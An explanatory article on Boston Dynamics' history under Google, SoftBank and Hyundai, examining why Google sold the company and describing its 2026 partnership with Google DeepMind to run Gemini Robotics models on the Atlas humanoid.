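# Google and Boston Dynamics: the 2013 purchase, the 2017 sale and the 2026 Gemini Robotics partnership

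## The company, its owners and the 2026 agreement

Boston Dynamics is an American robot maker based in Waltham, Massachusetts, with about 1,000 employees. It makes Spot, a four-legged inspection robot; Stretch, which moves boxes for logistics and retail firms; and Atlas, a humanoid, meaning a robot shaped roughly like a person. Google bought the company in December 2013, put it up for sale in 2016 and agreed in 2017 to sell it to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean car maker, took majority control in 2021. On 5 January 2026, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that they would work together to put Gemini Robotics, DeepMind's family of AI models for robots, on Atlas.

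### From hopping machines to Atlas

Boston Dynamics grew out of a university laboratory. Marc Raibert, an engineer with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the Leg Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and later ran it at MIT. At the laboratory, he developed the first self-balancing hopping robots. A machine that hops on one leg has no stable resting position. It is always partway through a fall, and its controller has to keep choosing where the foot lands next so that the fall turns into another hop. Engineers call this dynamic balance. A robot that balances this way can recover from a slip or a shove by moving a foot.

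Raibert spun Boston Dynamics off from MIT in 1992. Its early work was in software. Under a contract from a US Navy training centre, the company helped to replace videos about aircraft launches with interactive 3D simulations, which used human figures from DI-Guy, its program for simulating people. It passed DI-Guy to another simulation firm just before the sale to Google.

Boston Dynamics became known for robots built with defence money. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded BigDog, a four-legged robot that the company created in 2005 with three partner organisations to carry loads for soldiers. It was designed to carry 150 kg at a brisk walking pace and climb slopes of up to 35 degrees, over ground that would stop a wheeled vehicle. BigDog proved too loud for combat, and the project went no further. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires Boston Dynamics.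 Robot zoo to follow?* lists later robots including Cheetah, which could gallop at 29 miles per hour, and Rise, an insect-like robot that climbed vertical surfaces.

Boston Dynamics' humanoid robots began with PETMAN, a two-legged machine for testing chemical protection suits. It had to move like a person because a suit on a motionless dummy gets little wear. The company developed the first Atlas from PETMAN, again with DARPA's money and oversight, and showed it to the public in July 2013. This Atlas was hydraulic, meaning that fluid under pressure moved its joints. It had 28 degrees of freedom, the independent directions in which a robot's joints can move. The prototype drew its power through a cable. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme at DARPA, compared it to a one-year-old child who can barely walk and falls down a lot. Even so, a company video from that October showed Atlas balancing on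 one leg and staying upright when projectiles hit it.

DARPA intended Atlas for disaster work, and outside teams wrote much of the software that put it to use. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest prompted by the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, close a valve and use a power tool. At the 2015 finals, a team from the research institute IHMC came second with an Atlas, finishing the whole course in just over 50 minutes. Boston Dynamics supplied the robot's body and others supplied the software for the tasks, a division of labour somewhat similar to that in the 2026 agreement.

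### Owners since 2013

Google announced the purchase on 13 December 2013. Until then Boston Dynamics had worked mostly for the Pentagon and had never had a commercial contract, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Google tentatively enters the military industrial complex*. Google promised to honour the existing military contracts, but its executives indicated that they did not want new ones. Boston Dynamics had 80 employees at the time, according to Robohub's *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale* (2016). The Christian Science Monitor, citing the New York Times, counted the purchase as Google's eighth robotics acquisition in six months. Robohub counts nine in all under Andy Rubin, the Google executive behind them.

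The later sales are better documented because the buyers and sellers issued statements. In June 2017, SoftBank announced that one of its subsidiaries had agreed to buy Boston Dynamics from Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. The deal also included Schaft, a Japanese maker of two-legged robots that began in a University of Tokyo laboratory. In late 2020, SoftBank and Hyundai jointly announced that Hyundai would acquire about 80% of Boston Dynamics and SoftBank would keep about 20% (SoftBank, *Hyundai Motor Group to Acquire Controlling Interest in Boston Dynamics*, 2020). They announced the completion of the sale in another joint release (SoftBank, 2021).

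| Date | Event | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2013 | Google announces the purchase | Google (under Alphabet from 2015) |
| June 2017 | SoftBank announces an agreement to buy the company from Alphabet | SoftBank, once the deal closed |
| 11 December 2020 | Hyundai agrees to take about 80% | SoftBank, until completion |
| 21 June 2021 | Hyundai completes the purchase | Hyundai about 80%, SoftBank about 20% |
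| July 2026 | SoftBank exercises its option to sell its last 9.65% to Hyundai | Hyundai's companies and chair about 90%, with the rest due to follow |

The last row stems from the 2020 agreement, which gave SoftBank the right to sell its remaining shares to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics did not list on a US stock exchange. The company did not list, and SoftBank used the right days before it expired (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). By then new investment from Hyundai had diluted SoftBank's holding to 9.65%. HMG Global, an investment firm that three of the group's companies own jointly, held 56.3%; Chung Euisun, the group's executive chair, personally held 22.5%; and the logistics affiliate Hyundai Glovis held 11.25%. Hyundai said in July that it was still reviewing the purchase under its internal procedures.

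Sources disagree about which part of Google held Boston Dynamics between 2013 and 2017. Reference entries commonly name Google X, Google's laboratory for long-range projects, as the parent, but press coverage from March 2016 contradicts them. Bloomberg reported that month that Alphabet wanted to sell the company. Engadget's *Alphabet is looking to sell off Boston Dynamics* (2016) and The Next Web (2016) both repeat that Google folded Replicant, its internal name for the robotics group assembled from its 2013 purchases, into Google X and left Boston Dynamics out. The technology site 9to5Google dates that merger to December 2015. If that date is right, Google X could not have been the parent through Replicant for the first two years.

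Accounts conflict on whether Boston Dynamics ever belonged to Replicant. 9to5Google reported that Google never integrated the company into the group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google looks to sell robot-maker Boston Dynamics* says that Google moved it into Replicant, which disappointed people at Boston Dynamics who had wanted to stay a standalone company. Both reports drew on Bloomberg, so neither counts as independent confirmation. Both could be roughly right if Boston Dynamics was formally part of Replicant but kept its engineers separate in practice, though that is a guess. It is safe to describe the owner as Google and then Alphabet, which SoftBank named as the seller in 2017.

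### First contact through Gemini Robotics

Boston Dynamics and Google were in contact again by March 2025, almost ten months before they announced a partnership. The occasion was the release of the first Gemini Robotics models on 12 March. These are robot foundation models, large neural networks that engineers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks and robots. In older practice, engineers wrote a separate program for each job.

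Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, introduced two of the Gemini Robotics models in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025). One of them, also called Gemini Robotics, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands. *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (Axios, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a robot followed a command to dunk a miniature basketball in a toy hoop, although nobody had trained it on that task.

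The companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER, is an embodied reasoning (ER) model. It can look at a scene, plan a robot's steps and check progress, but it does not drive the motors. In Parada's example, the model uses an image of a coffee mug to work out a two-finger grasp for the handle and a safe path towards it. The robot's own low-level controllers, the software that turns a planned motion into forces at the joints, then carry out the movement.

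Parada named Boston Dynamics, Agile Robots, Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools as "trusted testers" of the ER model, and Axios named the same four companies that day. The arrangement was modest, and DeepMind's closer partner at the time was Apptronik, a Texas company with which it was building humanoids. A robot maker can also adopt an ER model with relatively little change, by connecting it to existing controllers and keeping its own methods of moving the machine. Parada did not describe what Boston Dynamics did with the model, so the arrangement is evidence of access and interest but little more.

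### What the two companies announced

Boston Dynamics (2026) announced the partnership on 5 January 2026 during CES, the annual electronics trade show in Las Vegas, where the two teams gave reporters more detail at Hyundai's press presentation. The stated aim is to integrate the Gemini Robotics models with the new Atlas so that humanoids can do a wide variety of industrial tasks, beginning in the car industry. Both companies will do the joint research, which they expected to start "in the coming months".

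Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, said the company needed a partner to "establish new kinds of visual-language-action models" for so complex a robot. This was a larger request than the 2025 tester arrangement, because a visual-language-action model issues the motor commands, and Boston Dynamics had handled control of movement itself for three decades. Parada said DeepMind wanted to explore what was possible with Atlas while it developed new models. Both statements refer to models that were still to be developed, which fits a research programme better than the delivery of a finished product.

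In a companion release, Boston Dynamics (2026) presented the all-electric product version of Atlas. It has 56 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the 2013 machine, and can lift 50 kg. The company had already committed its whole output for 2026. One fleet was to go to Hyundai's Robot Metaplant Application Center, a training site for robots, and another to Google DeepMind. On stage that day, the company showed the earlier electric prototype, which a human operator controlled remotely (Crowe, 2026, *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*).

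The two releases give no price or duration, no dated targets for what the robots should be able to do, and no terms on who will own the resulting models or the data from the robots. It is also unclear whether the partnership is exclusive. Crowe pointed out that Boston Dynamics already worked on AI with the Toyota Research Institute and with the Robotics and AI Institute, which Hyundai funds and Raibert directs, and that the new partnership's effect on those ties was unclear. TechSpot described the collaboration as covering Spot and reported that tests of Gemini on Atlas in Hyundai car plants would begin soon, but the partnership release names only Atlas and gives no date for factory work.

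Both the Gemini Robotics models and Boston Dynamics' leadership have changed since the announcement. The newest models at the time were Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*. DeepMind followed them with a new generation on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents it as a step towards whole-body control, which means coordinating legs, torso, arms and hands so that a robot can balance while it handles things. At Boston Dynamics, Robert Playter, the chief executive who had unveiled the product version of Atlas, stepped down in February, and after an interim period Rohit Prasad took over on 7 October. Prasad had been head scientist for AI at Amazon, according to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026).

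### In what sense a return

Crowe called the partnership a reunion, which is a fair description of the research ties. Google's researchers and Boston Dynamics' engineers are again working on the same humanoid, and at least one senior engineer has worked for both companies. Aaron Saunders spent nearly two decades at Boston Dynamics, including the whole period of Google's ownership, and rose to chief technology officer. He left in November 2025 to become DeepMind's vice president of robotics hardware engineering.

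The 2026 partnership gave Google no stake in Boston Dynamics. Neither company announced a purchase or an investment, and the partnership release identifies Hyundai as the majority shareholder. Six months later Hyundai was moving toward full ownership. Hyundai Motor Group lists collaboration with AI companies as one of three partnerships in its robotics strategy, which also sets a target of 30,000 robots a year by 2028. Google is a research partner to a company whose owner wants robots for its factories. DeepMind, the part of Google in the partnership, did not run the earlier venture. Google acquired DeepMind in January 2014, a month after it announced the purchase of Boston Dynamics, so the same parent owned both for about three years.

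Google thus had the robot maker and a leading AI laboratory in the same corporate group, but it put the robot maker up for sale 27 months after buying it. Why did Google sell? And what had changed by January 2026, in the robots and their software or in the business around them, that made Atlas worth working on again even though Google no longer owned it?

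## Why Google sold Boston Dynamics: three explanations

Three explanations for the sale have circulated since March 2016. The first is that Boston Dynamics had no product close to market. The second is that Google's robotics companies, spread across Boston, California and Tokyo, never worked as one group. The third is that Google's publicists did not want people to associate the company with a humanoid that some viewers found terrifying. The explanations overlap, and much of the evidence for all three comes from one Bloomberg article. All three also start from what Google hoped to do with robots in 2013.

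### The purchases of 2013 and the Replicant group

Andy Rubin co-founded Android, Google's mobile software business, before he turned to robots. In 2013 he bought seven small companies for Google in about six months. Robohub's *Stifled ambitions* (2017) describes them. Schaft, in Japan, was developing a humanoid. Industrial Perception had a computer vision system for loading and unloading trucks. Meka Robotics built robots for university researchers, and Redwood Robotics planned to compete with Baxter, a robot for small and medium-sized factories. Holomni made powered casters, wheels that let a vehicle move in any direction. Bot & Dolly made robotic camera systems like those used in the film *Gravity*, and Autofuss was a design and marketing firm that worked with it. Google bought Boston Dynamics that December.

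The companies Google bought covered robot vision, handling, wheeled movement and walking. None of them had a complete robot that a factory or warehouse could buy, so the plan depended on the companies combining their work.

Google would say only that the robotics division was a "moonshot", according to NDTV, and the press speculated about housekeeping robots and automated carers for the elderly. Better-informed sources told The New York Times, according to eWeek, that they expected Google to focus on manufacturing, especially electronics assembly, and on competing with Amazon in retail. Rubin told the newspaper that such a project needed time: "We need enough runway and a 10-year vision."

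Raibert welcomed the sale of his company to Google and was excited about working with Rubin, according to HRI Podcast's *The Story Of Boston Dynamics* (2022). He also became Director of Robotics at Google, according to *Marc Raibert*, a page from CBMM, an MIT research centre. Google did not disclose what it paid. Robohub reported one estimate of $60 million plus extensive stock options. The Robot Report, a trade site, ran the same article and also gave a later guess of $500 million.

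Rubin managed the companies lightly at first. Former employees told the news site Tech Insider that the companies were to continue their existing research while Google waited to see what ideas came of it, International Business Times reported. Meanwhile, Rubin hired 300 engineers, according to The Robot Report. He left Google in October 2014, ten months after it bought Boston Dynamics.

Google then tried to recruit a new leader from outside and failed. Accounts of who ran the group in the meantime do not quite match. According to Robohub's 2017 history, James Kuffner led it until January 2016, when he left for the Toyota Research Institute, and Aaron Edsinger succeeded him but later left too. According to Bloomberg, Jonathan Rosenberg was temporarily in charge in November 2015. Perhaps Kuffner ran the engineering while Rosenberg was the executive above him, but that is a guess. By either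 account, the group had several leaders in a year and a half, none of whom stayed.

### No product soon enough

On 11 November 2015, Rosenberg, a former Google senior vice president who advised Alphabet's chief executive, Larry Page, ran a meeting about the future of Replicant. Someone mistakenly posted the minutes on a forum that other Google workers could read, and one of them passed the minutes to Bloomberg. Bloomberg quoted them in *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up for Sale in Robotics Retreat* (2016).

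Rosenberg told the meeting that "a startup of our size" could not spend "30-plus percent of our resources on things that take ten years", and that the group needed enough revenue to cover its expenses within a few years. By "startup" he evidently meant the robotics group, so the 30% was a share of that group's resources, not Google's. Google was no doubt rich enough to wait, which is the obvious objection to the product explanation, but Rosenberg was asking Replicant to behave like a small company that could run out of money. Less than two years earlier, Rubin had asked for a ten-year vision, but Rosenberg now treated that timescale as a reason to stop.

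The quoted remarks do not name Boston Dynamics, but Raibert answered as if they applied to his company. According to the minutes, he argued that Google would get a good consumer product by letting the firm do research as it always had. He reasoned that if the firm built a machine that could move well, uses would follow. Rosenberg had asked when the revenue would come, but Raibert's reply, at least as reported, gave no date. He made a similar case years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*, where he argued for a bolder approach to how robots handle objects and accepted that "things aren't going to work very well for a while".

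This pressure was new across the whole company. Google had reorganised that year under Alphabet, a holding company that separated the main business from the moonshots and made their finances easier to see, as City A.M.'s *Robot rift revealed* explains. Alphabet's executives wanted every unit to have a plan for real revenue. They concluded that Boston Dynamics was unlikely to produce a marketable product in the next few years, according to two unnamed people in the Bloomberg article, extracted by Slashdot (2016).

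Astro Teller, the head of Google X, set a different condition for the robotics staff who joined his laboratory in December 2015. He told them at a private meeting that Google would reassign them if robots were not the practical solution to problems it was trying to solve, according to one attendee who spoke to Bloomberg. An engineer who starts with a problem such as unloading trucks may end up building an arm on wheels, or no robot at all. Boston Dynamics had started with legged robots and was looking for uses for them, so Teller's condition would have been hard for it to meet. The condition never formally applied to the company, because Google left it out of X.

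Google's lack of interest in new military contracts made the demand for revenue even harder to meet. Boston Dynamics continued to work under its existing contracts for a time, and in February 2015 the partners listed on its website included DARPA, the Navy, the Army and the Marines (Fortune, 2015). The main machine from this work was LS3, a larger successor to BigDog. Boston Dynamics designed it to carry 400 pounds, and Raibert recalled that it once carried about 1,000. Marines tried it on foot patrols, but the military then turned it down because it was noisy and hard to repair. Hackett (2017), who calls the robot BigDog, says the programme ended at the end of 2015.

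Boston Dynamics therefore lost its best prospect of a military customer at about the time of Rosenberg's meeting, and Google did not want it to look for another. As the old contracts ran out, Google would have had to pay a growing share of the company's costs, though this is an inference because neither company has published accounts for the unit. If it is correct, Google had helped create the expense it objected to, since outside contracts had largely paid for the laboratory before the purchase.

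### Boston, California and Tokyo

The first evidence for organisational failure is a refused project. Edsinger, then a director of robotics at Google in San Francisco, had tried to work with Boston Dynamics on a low-cost, electric, four-legged robot. He said he had met "a bit of a brick wall", according to the documents Bloomberg obtained.

An electric quadruped would have addressed several complaints. Hydraulic robots need a pump, and the pump and its engine had made the military machines too loud. Electric motors are quieter and simpler to maintain. A cheap electric quadruped was also probably the closest Google could have come to a product based on Boston Dynamics' skill with legs, and the company did later sell one, Spot. So the quarrel over Edsinger's project was also about whether Replicant would have something to sell. In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted, one of Bloomberg's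 unnamed sources likewise blamed the trouble mainly on both the reluctance of Boston Dynamics' executives to work with Google's engineers in California and Tokyo and the lack of near-term products.

Former employees who spoke to Tech Insider said that Google first tried to put a leadership structure over the robotics groups in early 2015, after Rubin had left. Managers began asking each team what it worked on, such as mobility or vision, and grouping the teams around a commercial product. They steered Boston Dynamics towards a robot that could help around the home, and asked for it to be electric rather than hydraulic so that it would be quiet. Many employees disliked this and kept to their own research. One remembered "a sense of us and them instead of a we" and said that the Boston office's response was "to put a higher wall up and protect their entity".

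This testimony suggests that the trouble at Boston Dynamics started when Rubin's successors, who lacked his standing, wanted to direct the company. For ten months under Rubin it had done as it liked, and it had understood that freedom to be part of the terms of the purchase. This complicates the usual explanation that Google's robotics group fell apart because nobody led it.

The job titles at the time reflected some of the confusion. Raibert and Edsinger, who worked on opposite coasts, were both Director of Robotics at Google. The title was probably a grade rather than a single post, but if so, neither man could overrule the other, and disputes between them had to go to an interim executive.

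Boston Dynamics had reasons to resist. It was more than 20 years old and had its own methods, and hydraulics gave its machines a great deal of force for their size. Google's aim had also changed. In 2013 the reported targets were factories and warehouses, but by 2015 managers were asking for a household robot, which has to be cheaper, quieter and safer around children than a factory robot. An engineer at Boston Dynamics could reasonably have wondered whether the aim would change again. Andra Keay (2016), who ran the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, was not surprised by the sale. She reposted the Bloomberg article when it came out and added that the company had "never really integrated" with Google.

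### Fear for Google's image

On 23 February 2016, Boston Dynamics posted a video of a new version of Atlas. The robot walked through snow without falling, lifted boxes onto a shelf while a man shoved it with a hockey stick, and got back up after a fall. More than 15 million people watched the video within weeks, according to Vision Systems Design. Many were impressed, and some left comments comparing the robot to the Terminator.

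Courtney Hohne, a director of communications at Google and the spokeswoman for Google X, wrote to colleagues that the technology press was excited about the video but that she was also seeing "some negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". She asked them to "distance X from this video" and advised them not to comment, since Google did not want to answer most of the questions it raised. Her emails ended up on the same internal forum as Rosenberg's minutes.

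Such worries had a reasonable business basis. Google earned its money from services that hundreds of millions of people used every day, and it needed them to trust it with their data. A unit with no revenue could do some harm to that trust while bringing Google little benefit yet. Boston Dynamics was a particular risk because its robots had military origins. Vanian (2016), in *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company*, contrasted them with friendlier consumer machines such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Next Web reported that X had already distanced itself from an earlier Boston Dynamics video, a Christmas scene with robots as reindeer. It also suggested that Google feared a repeat of the public backlash against Google Glass, its camera-equipped spectacles. The Christian Science Monitor suggested that the success of the videos may have made a sale inevitable.

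The order of events counts against that last suggestion. Rosenberg held his meeting more than three months before the Atlas video, and Google had left Boston Dynamics out of the move to X by December. One reason Hohne gave for silence, quoted in *Google Puts Boston Dynamics Up for Sale in Robotics Retreat*, was to avoid "a whole separate media cycle about where BD [Boston Dynamics] really is at Google". She could hardly have worried about that if the company's place at Google had been secure. The video seems to have drawn attention to a separation that was already under way.

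Hohne's emails are also easy to overinterpret. She asked for distance and silence, which is ordinary work for a publicist, and did not propose a sale in any of the quoted lines. International Business Times reported that Google feared the public would link Atlas with Skynet, the hostile AI of the Terminator films. That comparison was common among YouTube commenters, but it is not in the published quotations from the emails. Hsu, in *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem*, took the emails seriously but still concluded that the decision to sell had more to do with the lack of a commercial product.

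Raibert has since disputed how frightened people are. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that the media and YouTube commenters call the robots terrifying, but that when he takes Spot to his talks, people want to pose for selfies with it, pet it and put clothes on it. He admitted that these crowds may be self-selecting. Spot is also smaller and less humanlike than Atlas, so his experience does not show that Hohne misjudged the reaction in 2016.

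### How much rests on one article

Nearly every account of the sale from March 2016 goes back to one Bloomberg article. The minutes and emails in it are strong evidence of what Rosenberg, Edsinger and Hohne thought, because they were written at the time, with names attached, by people who did not expect outsiders to read them. The rest of the article's evidence comes from unnamed people. Two of them said that Alphabet had put the company up for sale because it saw no marketable product coming, which is the article's central claim. Bloomberg had a single source for the possible buyers and a single source for Teller's remarks to his staff. Google declined to comment.

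Most outlets that gave the same explanation were relying on one Bloomberg article, and some claims became more definite as they were repeated. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that Google "says" the company was unlikely to have a marketable product in the next two years. Google had not said this publicly, and Bloomberg's sources spoke of "the next few years". 9to5Google called the missing product the biggest reason for the sale, which is a fair reading of Bloomberg's opening paragraph, but the source who described the main problem had also listed the reluctance to cooperate.

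Tech Insider's interviews are more useful as a check because they came from former employees, not the leaked documents. They support Bloomberg's account of the distance between Boston and California, and add the request for a quiet household robot. These sources too are anonymous, and people who have left a company after a quarrel tend to remember it from one side. The retelling in International Business Times says that Boston Dynamics tried to appease Google with a video of Atlas sweeping a floor, but it credits the accompanying picture to IHMC, the research institute that had entered an Atlas in the DARPA contest. The sweeping was probably IHMC's own project and, if so, is not evidence of Boston Dynamics' attitude to Google.

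Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, is the most senior person from the company to have spoken about the sale since. In All-In's *In conversation with Sergey Brin* (2024), he said that Google had owned five or six robotics businesses, but "that was just a little too early". He said that general AI models could now take in images and understand a scene, and that without them the earlier work had been "on a treadmill that wasn't going to get anywhere without the modern AI technology". In a May 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that the robots were cool but "the software wasn't quite there" to make them useful, and that this had been so every time Google tried.

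Brin's account adds a cause to the product explanation. Rosenberg had complained that products would take too long, and Brin said this was because a robot that could walk still could not understand its surroundings or what people wanted it to do. Raibert instead emphasizes hardware, and said in 2024 that people who think robots no longer need new hardware are wrong.

Brin's account may be unreliable. He was speaking nine years after the events, while working on Google's AI models every day, and he could not remember the names of all the companies. None of the published quotations from 2015 and 2016 mentions a lack of AI. He also tends to explain failures by timing. In the 2025 interview he said the technology behind Google Glass had not been ready, but left out the hostile public reaction that The Next Web had in mind when it compared Glass with the Atlas video. He may have left similar problems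 out of his account of the robots. He did volunteer that he is not a fan of humanoids, and that he may be jaded because Google had bought at least two humanoid companies and later sold them.

If Brin is right about the timing, Rosenberg's figure was reasonable for Atlas. Boston Dynamics showed the robot's product version in January 2026, ten years and two months after the meeting.

### Weighing the explanations

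The lack of a product explains why Alphabet lost patience with robotics, but it explains less well why Google sold Boston Dynamics in particular, because none of the other companies had a product either. In a 2017 article for Bloomberg Businessweek, which Robohub quotes at length, Mark Bergen and Joshua Brustein wrote that none of the 2013 purchases had robots in use outside Alphabet's own offices. Yet Google moved most of the group into X and put Boston Dynamics on the market. The product explanation may still hold if legged robots were further from market than arms or vision systems, which would fit Rosenberg's complaint about ten-year projects.

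The organisational explanation accounts for the difference more directly. By late 2015, Google could move the California engineers to X and reassign them one by one, as Teller had warned. Boston Dynamics still had its own building, its own staff and its founder in charge, so a buyer could take over the whole company as it stood. Google tried to sell Schaft in the same deal, and Robohub describes Schaft as another company that never integrated with the rest. But Schaft also made walking robots, as Boston Dynamics did, so these two cases cannot show whether being separate or making legged robots mattered more.

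Worry about Google's image is needed to explain only the silence around the February video. That worry may also have left Boston Dynamics with few supporters at X when the sale came up, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Google already knew in 2013 that it was buying a military contractor famous for unsettling videos.

I think a strong leader could have delayed the sale, but could have prevented it only with Page's support. Unless Page accepted Rubin's ten-year horizon even after Alphabet began asking its units for revenue, a new head of robotics would have had to make the same calculation as Rosenberg. The best hope was probably Edsinger's electric quadruped. A leader with authority on both coasts might have made the teams build it, and the group might then have had something to show within a few years. But the former employees' accounts suggest that the Boston team would have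 fought such an order, and a leader who forced it through could have lost the engineers who knew how to make a robot walk.

Google gave up legged robots but kept working on other kinds. Robohub noted in 2016 that X was still using robots across its projects, and by October 2017 Hans Peter Brondmo was running a smaller team there, whose robot arms practised picking up objects and shared what they learned. Alphabet also kept its self-driving car division, Waymo. The robots Google kept stood on a bench or rolled on wheels. They were cheaper to run and suited a company whose main strength was machine learning.

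The evidence fits a sequence of causes better than a single one. Rubin, who had protected long-term research, left. Alphabet then asked Boston Dynamics for revenue on a schedule it could not meet. Boston Dynamics had also refused to merge with the other teams, which made it the easiest part to sell. The demand for revenue is the best-documented step. The importance of Rubin's departure is partly inferred from timing, since the pressure on Boston Dynamics began within months of it.

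### Fifteen months on the market

Bloomberg's source named two possible buyers in March 2016: the Toyota Research Institute, the car maker's AI and robotics laboratory, and Amazon, which made robots for its own warehouses. Toyota declined to comment and Amazon did not respond. Both were plausible buyers. Amazon had work for a machine that could lift boxes onto shelves, and the Toyota institute's new chief technology officer, Kuffner, had recently run Google's robotics group and knew what was for sale.

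Toyota looked like the favourite by early summer. Fortune's *Toyota Could Be the Buyer for Google's Robotic Dog* (2016) carried a Reuters report to that effect on 1 June. International Business Times, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, wrote that the institute had already hired several veterans of Google and Boston Dynamics and might buy Schaft as well. No sale to Toyota followed, and Boston Dynamics spent another year under an owner that was known to want to sell it.

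SoftBank agreed to buy Boston Dynamics in June 2017, about 15 months after the Bloomberg article. It had acquired the robot maker Aldebaran in 2012 and helped it develop the humanoid robot Pepper. It also ran SoftBank Robotics as a joint venture with the Chinese internet company Alibaba and the manufacturer Foxconn. According to Robohub, the two Google companies would give this venture mobility skills it lacked.

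The agreement also covered Schaft, whose humanoid had won the first round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2013, ahead of much better-known teams, before Schaft dropped out of the contest. SoftBank probably never took Schaft over, though many accounts say it bought both companies. MIT Technology Review later reported that Google was closing Schaft's two-legged robot project, which Google could not have done if SoftBank had owned the company. SoftBank did buy Boston Dynamics, and Raibert stayed in charge of it.

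## What happened under SoftBank and Hyundai

Boston Dynamics had a product on lease 27 months after SoftBank agreed to buy the company, and on general sale after three years. It also lost money every year from 2021 to 2025. The products could be used to argue that Google sold too early, and the losses to argue that it was right to sell.

### Spot and Stretch

Before the sale, Boston Dynamics had already shown the robot that became its first product. It unveiled a small electric version of Spot in June 2016, three months after the news that Alphabet wanted a buyer. The robot weighed 25 kg and had none of the noisy hydraulics of the military machines. In May 2018, under SoftBank's ownership, Raibert said that Spot was in pre-production and that contract manufacturers would build the first 100 that year. The company began leasing it to selected business customers in September 2019 and put it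 on general sale on 16 June 2020 for $74,500.

A year later, SoftBank said that hundreds of Spots were at work in power utilities, construction, manufacturing, oil and gas, and mining. *Hyundai Motor's bet on robot dog befalls murky outlook* (Kan, 2024) puts the number at more than 1,000 in 35 countries as of 2022. At the list price, 1,000 robots would have brought in about $75 million in total, before discounts and extras, which is a real but small business. Most buyers wanted a machine that could carry cameras and sensors around an industrial site, though some police forces used Spot too. Chung, Hyundai's chair, said at CES in 2022 that people would one day carry a Spot as they carry a phone, but that has not happened at Spot's list price.

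Spot also has rivals. An engineering professor who spoke to Kan anonymously asked how far ahead of similar robots Spot still was, such as those from the American firm Ghost Robotics. In December 2023 a Korean defence company announced a plan to buy 60% of Ghost for $240 million, which valued the whole firm at $400 million.

Stretch, which Boston Dynamics announced in March 2021, moves on a square wheeled base and has a mast with cameras and a single arm with suction pads that can lift boxes of up to 23 kg. It developed from Handle, a research robot that balanced on two wheeled legs, but does not need to balance itself. According to Van Houten, in *Our robotic future*, the logistics company DHL has signed on for more than 1,000 additional units, about as many as there were Spots in the world in 2022. DHL may not take them all, and Boston Dynamics does not advertise a price for Stretch from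 which to estimate the order's value.

Spot supports Raibert's belief that uses would follow from good movement, but Stretch looks more like the result of Teller's rule at Google X, which was to start from a problem. Google already owned much of the technology such a robot needs, because it had Industrial Perception's vision system for unloading trucks. The Californian teams and Boston Dynamics never combined their skills in a joint product. Under SoftBank, Boston Dynamics bought its own Californian vision company, Kinema Systems, in April 2019. It may have found it easier to work with engineers it had chosen and managed.

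### What the owners paid

Alphabet and SoftBank did not disclose the price of the 2017 sale, so outsiders cannot calculate SoftBank's profit. Google held Boston Dynamics for 42 months before it agreed to sell, and SoftBank agreed to sell control after another 42, so SoftBank was not obviously the more patient owner. *Tesla's Humanoid Rival Has Arrived* (Kim, 2026) credits SoftBank with turning a military developer into an industrial robot company, and says that research costs and low profitability then led it to sell.

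Hyundai Motor Group agreed to pay $880 million for 80% of Boston Dynamics, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Acquires 'Boston Dynamics' for 960 Billion KRW*. That price matches the $1.1 billion valuation that Hyundai and SoftBank announced for the whole company. When the deal closed in 2021, four buyers split the 80% stake. Hyundai Motor paid 374 billion won for 30% of the company, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis 249 billion for 20%, Hyundai Glovis 125 billion for 10%, and Chung 249 billion of his own money for 20%. Kim writes that critics in South Korea asked why the group was spending so much on a company that two richer owners had given up.

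After the purchase, Hyundai Motor Group bought new Boston Dynamics shares in three rounds between 2022 and early 2024, for about 510 billion won in all, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Future Lies in Robot Listing* (2024). SoftBank bought none, so its percentage stake fell. The price the owners paid per share hardly changed, despite three years of Spot sales and the launch of Stretch. Hyundai Glovis had paid about 117,000 won a share in 2021, and the new shares cost 130,000 won in 2022, 121,000 in 2023 and 118,000 in 2024.

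### Revenue and losses

Boston Dynamics is not publicly traded and publishes no accounts, but the Hyundai companies that own it report its results in their filings. The net losses in the table come from Kan for 2021 to 2023 and from Bizhankook's *Boston Dynamics' Valuation Approaches 30 Trillion Won* for 2024 and 2025. The dollar column uses the September 2026 exchange rate, about 1,346 won to the dollar, for every year. The won was stronger in 2021, so the early losses were somewhat larger in dollars at the time.

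| Year | Net loss, billion won | Net loss, million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 197 | 146 |
| 2022 | 255 | 189 |
| 2023 | 335 | 249 |
| 2024 | 440.5 | 327 |
| 2025 | 528.4 | 393 |

The five losses total about 1.76 trillion won, or $1.3 billion, more than the whole company was worth when Hyundai bought it. *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026) gives the same total from a Hyundai Glovis filing. The 2021 figure is the least certain. Kim puts it lower, at 110 billion won, perhaps counting only the months after Hyundai took over.

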